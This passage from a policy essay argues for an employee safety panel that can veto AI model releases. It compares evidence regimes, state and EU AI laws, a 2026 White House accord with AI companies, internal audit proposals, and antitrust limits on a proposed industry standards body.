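| Dangerous share of the models released at once | 1.2% | 4.0% | 3.2% |

Without any review, 5 per cent of released models would be dangerous. An approval based on full evidence cuts that to about 1 per cent, so it is informative to the public. With filtered evidence, the figure is still 4 per cent, and the approval is mainly useful to the company as advertising.

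With these numbers, an unbreakable veto with filtered evidence stops fewer dangerous models than a weak veto with full evidence. The last column probably understates what a weak veto can do, because real overrides would not be random. A committee that had also seen the evidence would overturn more of the mistaken refusals than the correct ones.

Filtered evidence would also damage the panel's reputation. For each dangerous model they stop, the reviewers delay 2.5 safe ones with full evidence and almost 7 with summaries. Management would see a panel that was usually wrong and would have a reasonable case for overriding it, even though management had caused the problem by withholding evidence.

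The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 release in 100 were dangerous, the same reviewers with full evidence would delay about 13 safe models for every dangerous one they stopped. Those delays could still be worthwhile if a dangerous release might kill thousands of people, but they would be hard to justify for minor updates. This is a good reason to limit the panel to new models and important changes.

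### What the law requires now

A charter is safer if someone outside the company can enforce it. Several laws and agreements could help, but only one requires anything like an internal veto.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | An internal veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
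| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| The EU's code of practice | Since 2025, for companies that sign | Go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable | No |
| California's agreement with OpenAI | Since October 2025 | Keep a board committee that can halt releases | Yes, for directors |

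SB 53 is the most useful of the state laws for this purpose. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they make sure their safety processes are carried out. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer does not follow its framework, so putting the charter in the framework would make a private promise enforceable by the state. The law also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use, which could alert officials to a model that the panel had not approved.

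SB 53 would offer only modest protection. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a leading AI company could treat as a cost of launching on time. A company could also avoid the penalty by repealing the charter rather than breaking it, because the law allows it to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's law has similar limits. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could compare the panel's decisions with release dates to find out whether management had ever gone ahead without approval. But an annual audit could not stop a release, and the first will not take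 place until 2028.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating the release decision itself. A company that signs it commits to developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Signatories also agree to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them and providing assurance that the process works. But each company decides who makes the judgment. OpenAI, for example, has its Irish subsidiary's board oversee these risks for EU purposes.

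An attorney general could ask another company to sign an agreement like OpenAI's, but with an employee panel. Google and Meta have less reason to sign, however, because neither has a restructuring that depends on the state's goodwill.

Besides the SAFE AI Act, Hashim and colleagues describe two bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still require an internal panel. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

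An internal veto would still be needed if the government had one, because officials depend on what the company finds and reports, and they can have their own conflicts of interest. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House's relationship with the federal centre for AI safety had raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A reviewer with protected access inside the company would give the public a second source of information.

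### Internal audit and the White House accord

Researchers proposed independent checks inside AI companies well before governments took an interest. Raji, Smart and colleagues suggested in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that internal auditors follow a system through its development and document each stage. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied a model from banking and other industries to AI companies. In this model, the teams that build a product manage its risks, risk and compliance specialists support and challenge those teams, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works.

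In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that a developer's internal auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that auditors slow a company down, that management can capture them, and that they help only if they are good enough to notice problems.

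SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised something close to this in an accord they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes what they find. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

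The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

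The accord asks companies that now leave releases to management to set up a committee that hears from internal and external auditors. Such a committee would be better informed because it would depend less on the chief executive's summary. But the accord does not give the committee, the auditors or the internal team a veto, so a company could still release a model after an auditor reported that a safeguard had failed.

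Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar criticism of outside evaluators before the companies signed. She told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as measurement standards, ways to report failed checks outside the company and a duty to fix the faults. The charter supplies some of these tools by making a failed check grounds for a refusal that the directors cannot override.

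### A shared standard and antitrust law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also working to set up their own standards body, as OpenAI confirmed in September (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

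Such a body could provide the agreed standard that AI reviewers lack. It could also make a protected panel a condition of membership, much as the American College of Surgeons required hospitals to have an organised medical staff.

It is less clear how the authority would make its members comply. The companies modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry because federal law requires most of them to belong to it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.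 Unless the law requires membership, a company could leave whenever it found the authority's standards inconvenient.

The same report describes a worry that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers who publish their models' weights. The authority would help define which models need evaluation, and its members would have a stake in the decision. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private standards association's meeting with new members to vote against approving plastic conduit. The Court held that the steel company that organised this could be liable under antitrust law. Standards bodies can reduce the danger by giving votes to people who do not work for the industry and by publishing the evidence for each standard.

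Having AI companies test one another's models before release, as Elon Musk has suggested, would make the conflict of interest worse. The companies have the expertise to find faults in a rival's model, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them. The partners of the Astoria Clinic had the same conflict when they reviewed a competing surgeon.

A charter that one company adopts for itself raises little antitrust risk, because the company is deciding how to make its own product. The risk grows when competitors agree to hold back products, and safety is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition was unreasonable. A voluntary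 accord with the White House would not exempt the companies from antitrust law, since an exemption generally has to come from Congress.

The companies can still do much of what the charter needs. They could agree on how to test for a dangerous capability, what records to keep and what qualifications a reviewer should have, while each company's panel decided on that company's releases. They should not agree on launch dates or promise to wait for one another unless Congress allows it. Without that permission, a panel that refused a release and the company's directors would both have to accept that a rival might go first.
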